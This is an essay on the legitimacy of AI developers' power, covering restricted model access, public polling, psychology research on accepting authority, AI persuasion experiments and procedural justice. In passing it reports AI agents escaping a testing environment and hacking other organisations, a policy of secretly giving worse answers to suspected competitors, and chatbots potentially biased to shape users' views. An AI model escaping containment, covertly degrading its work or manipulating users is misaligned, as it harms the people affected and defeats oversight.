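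Developers have begun to act on this reasoning by restricting their most dangerous capabilities to chosen users. According to the AI Policy Institute, in April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, to vetted partners who work on cyber defence. Defenders and attackers need much the same skill, since both must first find the weakness. If defenders get the model early, they can repair their software before attackers have anything as good. If everyone gets it at the same time, attackers may win, because they need only one weakness that defenders have not yet repaired.

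A company decides which organisations are on the list. Those on it gain valuable protection, while the rest have to hope that someone else fixes the software they use. Tilly would have asked where the danger comes from, since Anthropic built the model whose misuse it is offering protection against. Anthropic could reply that its rivals would soon have built something similar and might have been less careful. That is plausible, but every developer can say the same about its rivals.

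In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that centralising access to advanced AI can seem reasonable because the technology could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he objects that a company with this control begins to see itself as the technology's governor. His example is an Anthropic policy under which a model could give worse answers, without telling the user, when the user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski argues that the company was wrong to assume the decision was its to make, and that a better decision would not have fixed this.

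Konwinski also disputes the claim that fewer developers are safer. Medicine and aviation became safer, he argues, because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and closed companies shut most of those people out. He proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with access to the best models. This would help with mistakes that outsiders can find and correct, but less with a model that can break into hospitals' computers, because someone at the commons would still have to decide who may use that model. That person might have a better claim to decide than an Anthropic executive, which is Konwinski's main point.

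Many voters seem to agree with him about the mandate, though not necessarily about openness. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 62% preferred safety standards led by the government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. For the most capable models, 65% preferred required government review and 22% preferred voluntary review. The institute recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the margins are wide. The institute asked who should set the standards, which is slightly different from asking who should choose the users of a dangerous model.

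The same survey suggests that public rules could make people more tolerant of the industry. When the alternative was to allow local data centres with no AI rules, 57% chose to ban them, but only 38% did when the alternative included rules on safety, security and transparency. Those rules also included retraining for workers, so safety may not explain the whole difference.

Warnings about dangerous AI can also lead the government, a more powerful protector than the developers, to step in. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recounts that the Trump administration at first appeared to oppose restrictions on the leading developers because of competition with China. After Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly, some officials began saying that some regulation might be prudent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the United States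 and China would discuss how to keep such models away from non-state groups. Anthropic's warning thus weakened the case for leaving it and other developers alone.

### Giving up rights for private protection

In these cases a company protects the public by withholding something. Companies might also sell protection directly. The economist Samuel Hammond imagined how this could happen in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. He thought events might take this course if the American government adapted slowly to AI, and he hoped for a different outcome.

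Hammond begins with Hobbes' idea that people need a stronger authority when they become more able to harm each other. AI gives ordinary people new ways to do harm, so the demand for monitoring grows, but the US Constitution limits how far the government can meet it. In one of his examples in the Foundation for American Innovation series, a nearly perfect lie detector is of limited use to a prosecutor because the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves. The amendment doesn't bind private employers. An existing law forbids them to force lie detector tests on workers, but Hammond thinks it would become unenforceable once a secret recording of someone's face was enough to detect a lie. The most intrusive monitoring therefore moves into private hands.

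In his account, people would accept it because they already make such trades. Casinos track how much their customers drink, comedy clubs take away phones, and employers monitor what their staff do at work. Anyone who dislikes the terms can leave. In the scenario, neighbourhoods buy drones and share cameras that recognise a known burglar by his walk. By the 2040s, many cities have turned themselves into company towns that scan every vehicle at the boundary and test the sewage for engineered pathogens. Few people without private guards leave these towns except to travel to another secure zone, and armed militias threaten those who remain in the countryside.

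Each step in this story resembles something people already do, so it is believable that they would take the next one. Hammond points to ride-hailing apps, which replaced publicly regulated taxis for most trips in New York within about five years despite fierce resistance. But the right to leave, which makes the early trades fair, is worth much less by the end, when residents are closer to Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea. A customer who dislikes a comedy club's rules can go to another club, while a resident who dislikes the checkpoint can only move to another company town or take her chances with the militias.

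Airports, Hammond's leading example of private order, are also less private than his argument requires. He acknowledges that public bodies own most American airports, and a federal agency screens most of their passengers, so travellers who put up with the searches are mostly submitting to a government.

The sellers in Hammond's scenario are mostly landlords, cities and security firms, and they compete with each other. AI developers would hold similar power only if all these sellers depended on a few companies' models. Hammond comes close to describing this when he imagines private infrastructure providers taking over governments' power to permit new AI systems. He also assumes that the biggest models will be easy to control. If they were hard to control, people would be buying security from companies whose own products threatened them.

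### Whether feeling powerless makes people want authority

Fear of crime or war gives people a practical reason to want a protector. Some psychologists think there is also a less rational one. According to compensatory control theory, people find it distressing to think that events are random, and normally reassure themselves by believing they control their own lives. When that belief weakens, they compensate by putting more faith in something outside themselves that seems to keep order, such as a government or a god.

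Aaron Kay and colleagues (2008) tested this in *God and the Government*. In the first experiment, some people wrote about a recent good event they had brought about themselves, and others about one they had not controlled. The second group afterwards reported a stronger belief in a God who controls events. Both groups recalled pleasant events, so bad mood was an unlikely explanation. In another experiment, people reminded of their lack of control defended their country's social and political system more strongly. The researchers also found, in surveys from 67 countries, that people who felt less control over their lives wanted the government to take more responsibility.

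The theory would matter a great deal for AI developers if it were right, because AI makes many people feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Under the theory, a developer could gain support by making the world feel less controllable and presenting itself as the one that understands it.

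The experimental evidence has since weakened. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory Control and Religious Beliefs*, repeated the religious experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Kay himself joined the team, and they registered their methods before collecting the data so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. Remembering a lack of control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country, and the data gave moderate to strong evidence that there was no effect.

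Hoogeveen and colleagues did find that Americans who generally felt less control over their lives believed more in a controlling God, though this pattern did not appear among the Dutch. This is a correlation, and belief in such a God might lead people to think they control less. The researchers also tested only the religious version, so their result does not refute the finding about governments. It is still a good reason to doubt that finding, because Kay and colleagues had used the same kind of memory task.

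Even if people turn to authority when they feel powerless, they may not turn to the companies that made them feel that way. In the 67-country analysis, the link between low control and support for government was stronger among people who thought well of their government, and few Americans think well of AI developers' leaders. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted the government to take charge. This is consistent with compensatory control, but the voters may simply have thought that dangerous products need regulation.

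### When the protector causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Straits Times, neither company knew about the intrusion at first. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) mentions other recent incidents in which agents from major technology companies breached research institutions and government agencies.

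A company that asks for trust because it can keep powerful AI under control should lose some of that trust when its AI escapes. Polls are only a rough test of this, but they show little change in overall opinion. In late September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the incident. In September, 86% favoured making developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Support for stricter control may have been just as high before, since 78% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents in June already preferred mandatory standards to no regulation.

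The incident may have changed so little for several reasons. The victim was another technology company, so most people lost nothing. Those who already distrusted developers had little trust to withdraw. The Quinnipiac question was also about daily life, which a break-in at Hugging Face hardly affects. Finally, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. For the larger group, a developer that keeps criminals away from its models still offers something useful, even after its own agents have misbehaved.

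Both defenders and critics of concentrating AI development in a few companies can cite the incident. A defender can argue that if a company with OpenAI's money and expertise lost control of its agents, thirty poorer companies would lose control more often. A critic can answer that the danger came from one of the few developers the public was supposed to rely on, and that restricting access to a model doesn't protect anyone from the company that runs it. The incident supports the critic more directly because the break-in happened, whereas the defender relies on a comparison with smaller developers, few of which could have built such capable agents.

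The incident weakens the case for letting developers supervise themselves. In the calculation above, three developers were safer than thirty only because each was assumed to keep its risk low, and outsiders have to be able to check that assumption. OpenAI later showed some restraint. Pointer reports that in September the company cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. This probably reduced the danger, but people who distrust the company's leaders will find it less reassuring if those leaders can also decide alone when the next model is safe enough.

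## Beliefs that make the power seem right or inevitable

A company's leaders can decide alone when a model is safe enough only if other people think that those leaders are fit to decide, or that nobody could stop them anyway. Developers and their admirers give several reasons to think them fit, and so to approve of their power: a mission to benefit humanity, superior expertise, a founder's special vision and a record of responsible conduct. Developers also argue that someone will build advanced AI whatever the public wants, which is a reason to stop resisting their power but not to approve of it.

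### Reasons to trust the developers

OpenAI's 2018 charter states the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, "benefits all of humanity". Anyone who finds this reassuring has to believe that the company means it, that investors will not divert it from that mission, and that its leaders can tell what would benefit humanity. Even then, good intentions do not obviously give anyone the right to decide for others, just as a surgeon who wants to heal a patient still needs the patient's consent.

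Critics can also hold a company to its mission. When OpenAI planned in 2024 to remove its business from its non-profit parent's control, former employees and co-founder Elon Musk opposed the plan by citing the mission. In 2025 the company announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

The claim to expertise is easier to support, since the people who build AI models do know a great deal about them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relied on this in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that "people who don't build AI systems every day are wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories of AI behaviour turn out to be wrong. He was answering pessimists who think that AI will inevitably seek power, and he may be right about them. But expertise supports a right to decide only if the decision is technical. A developer may know best whether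 its model could help someone make a dangerous virus, but it has no special knowledge of how much of that risk a country should run in return for faster medical research.

Founders' admirers justify this power by the founder's personal gifts. From the New World's *The Divine Right of Founders* describes Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others as cultivating "a reputation akin to local gods" and credits them with "special revelatory insight" into their companies. These are a commentator's descriptions, not the founders' own, though the piece also quotes the investor Peter Thiel calling a startup "the largest endeavor over which you can have definite mastery". This view closely resembles Weber's charismatic authority. To accept it, people have to believe that the founder succeeded more through a rare gift than through luck, and that someone with a gift for running a company should also make decisions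 for people outside it.

Some employees may believe this. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. But his departure had also put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares at a high price, so devotion was probably not their only motive. The wider public doesn't have that financial motive and, judging by the Quinnipiac poll, has little trust in AI companies' leaders.

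Anthropic most often claims to be a responsible steward. Amodei has written of "those of us who wanted to handle it responsibly". At an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said that shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had delayed the first version of its Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to "kick off a race". He also said that Anthropic was the first to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions as models become more dangerous.

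The delay is better evidence than a mission statement because, by Amodei's account, the company lost business as a result. A listener still has to believe that the company will show the same restraint when more money is at stake, and Amodei gives some reasons for doubt. He writes in his essay that filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Nothing requires companies to keep such filters, and he worries that some will drop them to save money. He also writes that Anthropic has sometimes drawn lines in its scaling policy that "turn out to be silly in retrospect". That is probably true of any early set of rules, but Anthropic has to obey these rules and also decides whether they were silly.

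### "Someone will build it"

In the same essay, Amodei argues that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. A month later, Fortune (2026) quoted him comparing AI to a tsunami already visible on the horizon, and added that Anthropic had helped to create the wave. Because a tsunami is a natural event, the comparison leaves out Anthropic's role in building AI and the possibility that people could vote against it.

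Each company can be right that its own withdrawal would make little difference, even if withdrawal by all of them would make a large one. Suppose five companies are racing to build a system, each two months behind the one ahead. If the leader dropped out, the system would arrive two months late. If any other company dropped out, it would still arrive on time. But if all five stopped, nobody would have the system until a sixth company caught up.

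Amodei makes the race-with-China argument that if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on. But he also proposes denying those countries advanced chips, to give democracies a few years to build AI more carefully under common legal rules. So even on his account, governments can affect how fast AI is developed and under what conditions. By September 2026 major developers were calling for a slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with the view that none is possible.

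Someone who believes AI is inevitable has reason to think its developers' power is inevitable only if they also believe that whoever builds the technology must control it. History gives little support for this second belief. Britain would probably have had railways whichever companies built them, and Parliament still regulated fares and later nationalised the railways.

A company that argues its AI models are inevitable also gives up some credit for its achievements. If its rivals would have built the same model two months later, it has brought forward any resulting cures by only two months. The usual reply is that a careful company will build the model better than a careless one, so the inevitability argument depends on the company being a responsible steward.

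### Whether people want to think the system is fair

Some psychologists think people are inclined to believe arguments like these because it is uncomfortable to live under an arrangement they think is unjust. System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, holds that people have a motive, separate from their own interests and those of their group, to see existing social, economic and political arrangements as fair. According to *System Justification Among the Disadvantaged*, the theory attributes this motive to people's needs to avoid uncertainty, reduce distress and threat, and share a view of the world with others.

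It is unclear how the theory applies to AI developers. According to *The association between system-justifying ideologies and attitudes toward the social market economy*, the beliefs people use to justify the system include the ideas that markets are fair and that success reflects merit. Someone who holds these beliefs may conclude that AI companies have earned their position. But the companies are also disrupting existing arrangements, so an accountant with a strong motive to defend the status quo might well defend her profession against them.

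The theory's most surprising claim is that disadvantaged people sometimes defend a system more than those who benefit from it. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*. A rich man can think well of himself, his group and the system without contradiction, but a poor man who thinks well of himself has to explain why the system treats him badly and why he goes along with it. He can end the discomfort by deciding that the system is fair. If this happened with AI, the workers who lost most from it might become some of the developers' firmest defenders.

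In *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, Brandt (2013) tested whether people of lower status see the system as more legitimate, using two long-running American surveys and the multi-country World Values Survey, with 151,794 people in total. In most cases the average effect was practically zero or reversed, with people of higher status seeing the system as more legitimate. The reasoning behind the claim also implies that the effect should be stronger in countries with more civil liberties, where people are more likely to feel that they have chosen to go along with the system. Brandt found weak evidence at best for this, and concluded that the effect is "not a robust phenomenon".

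The 2020 study used new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries, and again people of higher status saw the system as more legitimate. The researchers looked for conditions that would reverse the pattern, such as high inequality or weak attachment to one's own group, and found some that weakened it but none that reversed it. Other researchers have found the predicted effect in particular samples, so it may sometimes occur, but it is too unreliable to suggest that people harmed by AI will generally come to defend the companies responsible.

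These results do not refute the broader idea that people like to think well of the system they live under, but they would also be expected if people simply approve of arrangements that treat them well. People can also endorse a system's ideals without supporting the system itself. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that people of every status endorsed those ideals more to promote a better system than to defend the actual one, and that people of low status were more likely to notice the gap between the two. Similarly, people may agree that AI should benefit all of humanity but think that the present companies are failing to achieve this.

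### Once a change takes effect

A narrower form of rationalisation has better support. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, of people's attitudes just before and just after a change took effect. The changes were a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain places in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people rationalised the change more in the days after it took effect than in the days before.

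The timing matters because most people can't learn whether a policy works in a few days. Someone who comes to like a new road after driving on it for a year may have found that it saves her time. But if she thinks better of a president two days after his inauguration, she has probably learned very little about how he will govern.

Laurin concludes in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (Association for Psychological Science) that polls taken before a new measure will overestimate the eventual opposition to it. This could apply to data centres. Most of the Americans who told pollsters they opposed one in their area presumably did not yet live near one, and might mind it less once it was running.

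Laurin's results are less useful to a developer who merely says that AI is inevitable. People do rationalise what they expect to happen, so a convincing prediction might soften some opposition. But the additional effect she measured came when the change happened. Her examples also had a clear starting date, whereas AI has arrived through hundreds of products and model releases. There may be no single day on which people start to treat the developers' power as settled. They can also see that parts of it are not settled, since voters have recently blocked data centres.

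Many people can also remain opposed despite rationalisation. In Gallup's first poll of Trump's presidency, 45% of Americans approved and 45% disapproved. The effect also varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, but that attitudes shifted less after it legalised same-sex marriage.

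All of these changes came from elected officials, voters or courts. People who accept a smoking ban may do so partly because they think the government has the right to impose one. Laurin did not study decisions by private companies, and people may be slower to accept a rule if they doubt that whoever made it had the right to do so.

### AI as a means of persuasion

Developers might also use AI itself to change what people believe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the groups he thinks most likely to misuse powerful AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for the head of one. These companies have the models, the computing capacity and daily contact with huge numbers of users, and he thinks they could use their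 products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base".

Current models are good at changing minds in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

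| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The researchers let the debaters, who included four world champions, choose the proposals they would argue for, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Even so, none of the human persuaders matched the AI's average.

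The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

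In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect faded. Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

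None of the conversations concerned an AI company. Participants had no reason to suspect that their partner had a stake in a British policy proposal, but they might be suspicious if a company's chatbot told them the company deserved its power. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. However, readers cannot learn from such a label that the message serves the interests of the company that built the AI.

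A developer would also need to keep its users persuaded for years. The researchers do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters because some people talk to a chatbot every day. But ordinary use does not seem to have made the heavy users in the Annenberg survey support the industry.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers decide which positions their models will argue for. A company could train its chatbot to argue strongly against breaking up AI companies and only weakly for it. This would be an example of what the political theorist Steven Lukes called power that shapes people's wants. Users would find this bias harder to notice than open propaganda, but outsiders could detect it by putting the same questions to several companies' models. That check would fail if one developer had no serious rivals, or if all developers gave their models the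 same bias.

### Whether executives' warnings have weakened these beliefs

Amodei also warns in his essay of terrorist attacks that could kill millions, permanent dictatorship and mass unemployment. Such warnings should make it harder to believe that a company's work will benefit everyone. But they may strengthen its claim to expertise, because the people who build the models seem well placed to know how dangerous they are. They can make an executive look honest, or reckless for continuing. They also make the inevitability argument more important to the company, because an executive who thinks his product might cause a catastrophe has to explain why he is still building it.

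Journalists were divided about the essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than for its warnings. Quartz described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". SiliconANGLE (2026) praised Amodei's proposals but discounted his optimism because he is "one of the people who will reap the rewards". His frankness has not obviously hurt the company. Amodei writes that people told him to stop advocating regulation that the government opposed, but that he continued and Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold that year.

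No published poll or experiment seems to have isolated the effect of such warnings on the public. The available surveys show what people thought at various times, but any change could equally be due to job losses, escaped agents or party politics. Opinion barely changed in the Reuters polls when developers called for a slowdown.

Judging by the Politico and Verasight polls, many Americans nevertheless share the executives' fears without trusting the executives. The polls do not show that the executives' warnings caused those fears, since people may have learned to fear AI from films or scientists. But they suggest that a company cannot count on winning trust by admitting the danger.

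Amodei himself writes that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies and that outsiders should watch them carefully. A reader who believes him has a reason to want someone else to check Anthropic's decisions, however much she admires him for saying so. Amodei also thinks a public backlash could be a useful corrective, though he considers much of it misdirected, for example at data centres' water use.

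## Fair procedure and public participation

People who distrust a company's leaders may still accept a decision if they think the leaders reached it fairly. Similarly, most people who lose a court case obey the ruling, though few do so because they admire the judge. Psychologists call the fairness of a process procedural justice, and since the 1970s they have studied how far it can make an unwelcome result acceptable. Their findings suggest what AI developers might gain by publishing their rules, hearing complaints and consulting the public.

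### What makes a decision seem fair

In the spring of 1984, the American psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone. He asked what they thought of the city's police and courts, whether they had dealt with either in the past year, and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. A year later he interviewed 804 of them again, chosen at random, to see whether those whose views had changed now behaved differently.

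People who considered the authorities legitimate reported obeying the law more. People were more likely to consider the authorities legitimate if they thought police and judges used fair procedures. Winning mattered less to them than dealing with honest, neutral officials who listened and treated them with respect.

Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), studied 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or courts. Seven things affected whether they thought officials had acted fairly: the officials' efforts to be fair, honesty, ethical conduct, freedom from bias, the quality of decisions, the chance to present their case, and the chance to have mistakes corrected. An AI company could provide some of these fairly cheaply by opening an appeals office.

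People will give up time and money for a hearing. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how New Jersey tried to relieve its courts in the 1980s by sending small car-accident claims to informal arbitration. Officials expected fewer hearings, but private settlements fell from 92% of cases to 45% because many people who would have settled chose a hearing instead. The reason they gave most often was that they wanted to tell their side of the story. In federal courts in nine states, litigants could reject an arbitrator's award and go to trial. Whether they accepted the award depended more on how fair they thought the hearing was than on the award's size.

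MacCoun also reports that people care more about fair treatment in conflicts within their own group, and more about the outcome in conflicts with outsiders. Chicagoans may have felt that the city's courts were in some sense theirs. A subscriber has less reason to feel that way about OpenAI, so a company might gain less than a court from equally fair procedures. This is an inference, since the underlying studies mostly concerned disputes at work.

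The same research can help people in power manipulate others. In one case MacCoun describes, lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared the client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement.

### Whether winning matters more

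Tyler's survey shows that judgements of fairness and legitimacy are correlated, but not which causes which. The political scientist James Gibson questioned Tyler's interpretation in 1991, suggesting that people who already respect a court may simply assume that its procedures are fair. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* describes an experiment designed to settle the dispute, but the results did not confirm Gibson's view or support Tyler's. Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, still saw no good evidence in 2020 that training police officers to treat people fairly makes those people obey the law more.

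People may also judge a procedure's fairness by its outcome. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) ran 27 experiments in Sweden, then one more to check the results. In some, they gave school classes about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how each class decided. In others, people read about a decision made by voters, politicians or expert officials, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. The researchers recorded beforehand which result each person wanted, and afterwards asked how fair the process was and how willing the person was to accept the decision.

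One experiment involved 312 adults and the ban on religious symbols. On a scale from 0 to 1, people were 0.10 more willing to accept the decision if it came from a referendum instead of from experts. They were 0.40 more willing if it was the decision they wanted. The researchers traced how each effect arose:

- A referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each full point of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. Multiplying the two gives about 0.11, which accounts for all of the referendum's effect.
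- Getting the preferred result raised acceptance directly by 0.32. It also raised perceived fairness by 0.196, which added another 0.07 (0.196 × 0.378).

People thought the same procedure was fairer when they liked the result. Across the experiments, the result mattered about twice as much as the procedure, and it rarely made a difference whether experts or elected representatives decided. The stakes were low, and most participants were high-school students, but the adults responded in much the same way.

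In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study in which people voted on proposals under different procedures, one participant said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Other participants cared about the process, and those who could neither express their views nor see how others had voted found it hollow.

A developer therefore cannot expect an appeals office to win over someone who has lost her job to AI. But Esaiasson and colleagues measured acceptance of single decisions, and someone can reject a city council's decision while accepting that the council had the right to make it. For a company that makes rules for millions of people, public acceptance of its right to make them matters more than the popularity of any one rule.

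### Why good behaviour may not be enough

This right is central to Abiri's argument. Engineers who work on alignment try to make AI systems pursue good objectives and behave safely. Abiri argues that even if they succeeded completely, people could still ask who chose the objectives and by what right. He distinguishes usefulness from authorisation, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

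Abiri identifies three obstacles to legitimacy that better performance does not remove, one of which is opacity. Machine-learning models are too complex for most people to understand, and companies keep their data and methods secret. If an applicant cannot find out why an AI system rejected her, even a correct decision will look arbitrary. Abiri says companies could publish stable principles, send a short letter of reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and offer a predictable way to have that decision reconsidered. He doesn't think they must explain every output.

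A government agency that automates its decisions may refuse someone a benefit without giving reasons the person can understand, change its rules by updating a model instead of consulting the public, and keep too few records for a court to review its decisions. Abiri argues that greater accuracy cannot make up for this, because clear reasons, public consultation and court review are part of why citizens accept an agency's authority.

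Private rule-making is the obstacle that concerns AI developers most directly. AI companies decide what people across the world can ask a model to do, but no political community has authorised them to. Companies can make their rules look more like law by publishing them, keeping them stable and applying them consistently. Abiri calls this thin legality, and thinks it helps. He cites an experiment in China in which it raised perceived legitimacy even for online censorship, though less than signs of fair treatment did. But he warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which a company advertises procedures that constrain nothing. Thick legality requires the community itself to make the rules, through institutions that people accept as representing them.

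Abiri proposes three principles:

- **Integration.** Institutions that people already recognise, such as legislatures and regulators, should make the important rules. A public body might adopt a constitution for AI models after citizens' panels have debated it, and revise it on a fixed schedule. Different countries could add their own provisions.
- **Familiarity.** People should be able to find the rules and predict how they will apply. This requires plain language, stable categories, advance notice of changes and reasons in a form that the country's public already trusts.
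- **Contestation.** Someone whom a decision harms should be able to challenge it and get an impartial review by a published deadline. Reviewers need guaranteed access to the evidence and the power to order a remedy. If many people complain about the same rule, the rule-makers should have to reconsider it.

The evidence most directly supports contestation, because Tyler's participants cared about being heard and having mistakes corrected. The evidence for integration is weaker. In the Swedish experiments, it rarely mattered whether experts or politicians made a decision, though companies were not among the options. Integration also needs an institution that people trust, and many Americans in the Little Tech Association's poll trusted none of the listed institutions to manage AI. If Congress set the rules instead of Anthropic, people might distrust Congress too.

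Abiri also interprets public resistance as a sign that authorisation, reasons or a route of appeal is missing. That is surely true of some resistance, but many Ohio voters who opposed data centres were worried about electricity bills, and better authorisation would not reduce the electricity a data centre uses.

### The court that Facebook built

Meta's Oversight Board is Abiri's main example of what procedure can and cannot achieve. Meta, then called Facebook, set up the board in 2020 to hear appeals against its decisions to remove or keep posts. The members, who include lawyers and former politicians, publish reasons for their decisions. The company promises to carry out their rulings on individual posts, but their advice on its general rules is not binding.

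The board's most famous case began in January 2021, when Facebook suspended President Trump indefinitely after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. The board agreed that a suspension was justified but objected that no published rule allowed an indefinite one, and it gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook then set the suspension at two years. This was a gain in fairness, because outsiders made the company follow its own rules instead of inventing a punishment.

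A spokesman for Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, raised a different objection, saying that lawmakers should set the limits of free speech, not the managers of social media companies. The board could not answer this objection, however good its reasoning, because its authority came from Facebook. Abiri's central claim is that court-like procedures can justify how a company applies its rules, but not its right to make them.

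In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting or warning the Oversight Board, according to Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*. She concludes that an overseer set up by a company can examine only what that company allows, and only for as long as the company allows it. Meta's other shareholders could not remove Zuckerberg either, because he holds a majority of the votes.

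That conclusion is fair, but the board still has some use. Users whose posts it restores benefit from it, and they might well think better of Meta's moderation without changing their view of Zuckerberg's power.

### What AI developers have tried

AI developers have gone furthest in publishing their rules. Since 2024, OpenAI has published a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and it lists the changes in each version. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026 that explains the reasons behind its rules. Both companies' documents partly meet Abiri's principle of familiarity, although few users will read documents this long.

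Anthropic's 2026 constitution also tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks constrain it, and whether they use it openly. Critics can apply the same tests to Anthropic, which does better than most companies on openness because it published the constitution. But the rule offers limited protection against Anthropic, since the company can rewrite it.

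Anthropic has also let members of the public draft a constitution. In the 2023 Collective Constitutional AI exercise, it worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to consult about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform, to propose 1,127 short statements and vote on each other's, casting 38,252 votes in all. The software grouped people who voted alike, and the organisers looked for statements that had support in every group, so that a large group could not outvote a small one.

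The organisers turned these statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in a test covering nine categories, such as age and race. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless.

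The exercise shows that a company can train a model on publicly written rules without making it worse. But it gave the public little power, because Anthropic organised it, turned the public's statements into training instructions and decided what to do with the result. Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products, though it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. A method that looks for agreement also tends to leave out the questions that divide people most, which the company then has to answer itself.

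Public consultation can achieve more when a government runs it. Stanger describes how Taiwan's elected government responded to a wave of deepfake investment scams in 2024. Its digital ministry used a text-message lottery to recruit 447 citizens, who debated what online platforms should do and gave non-binding advice. Many at first favoured compulsory transparency about algorithms, but support fell by 27.5 points as they considered the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the legislature passed a law that made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and required disclosure of deepfakes.

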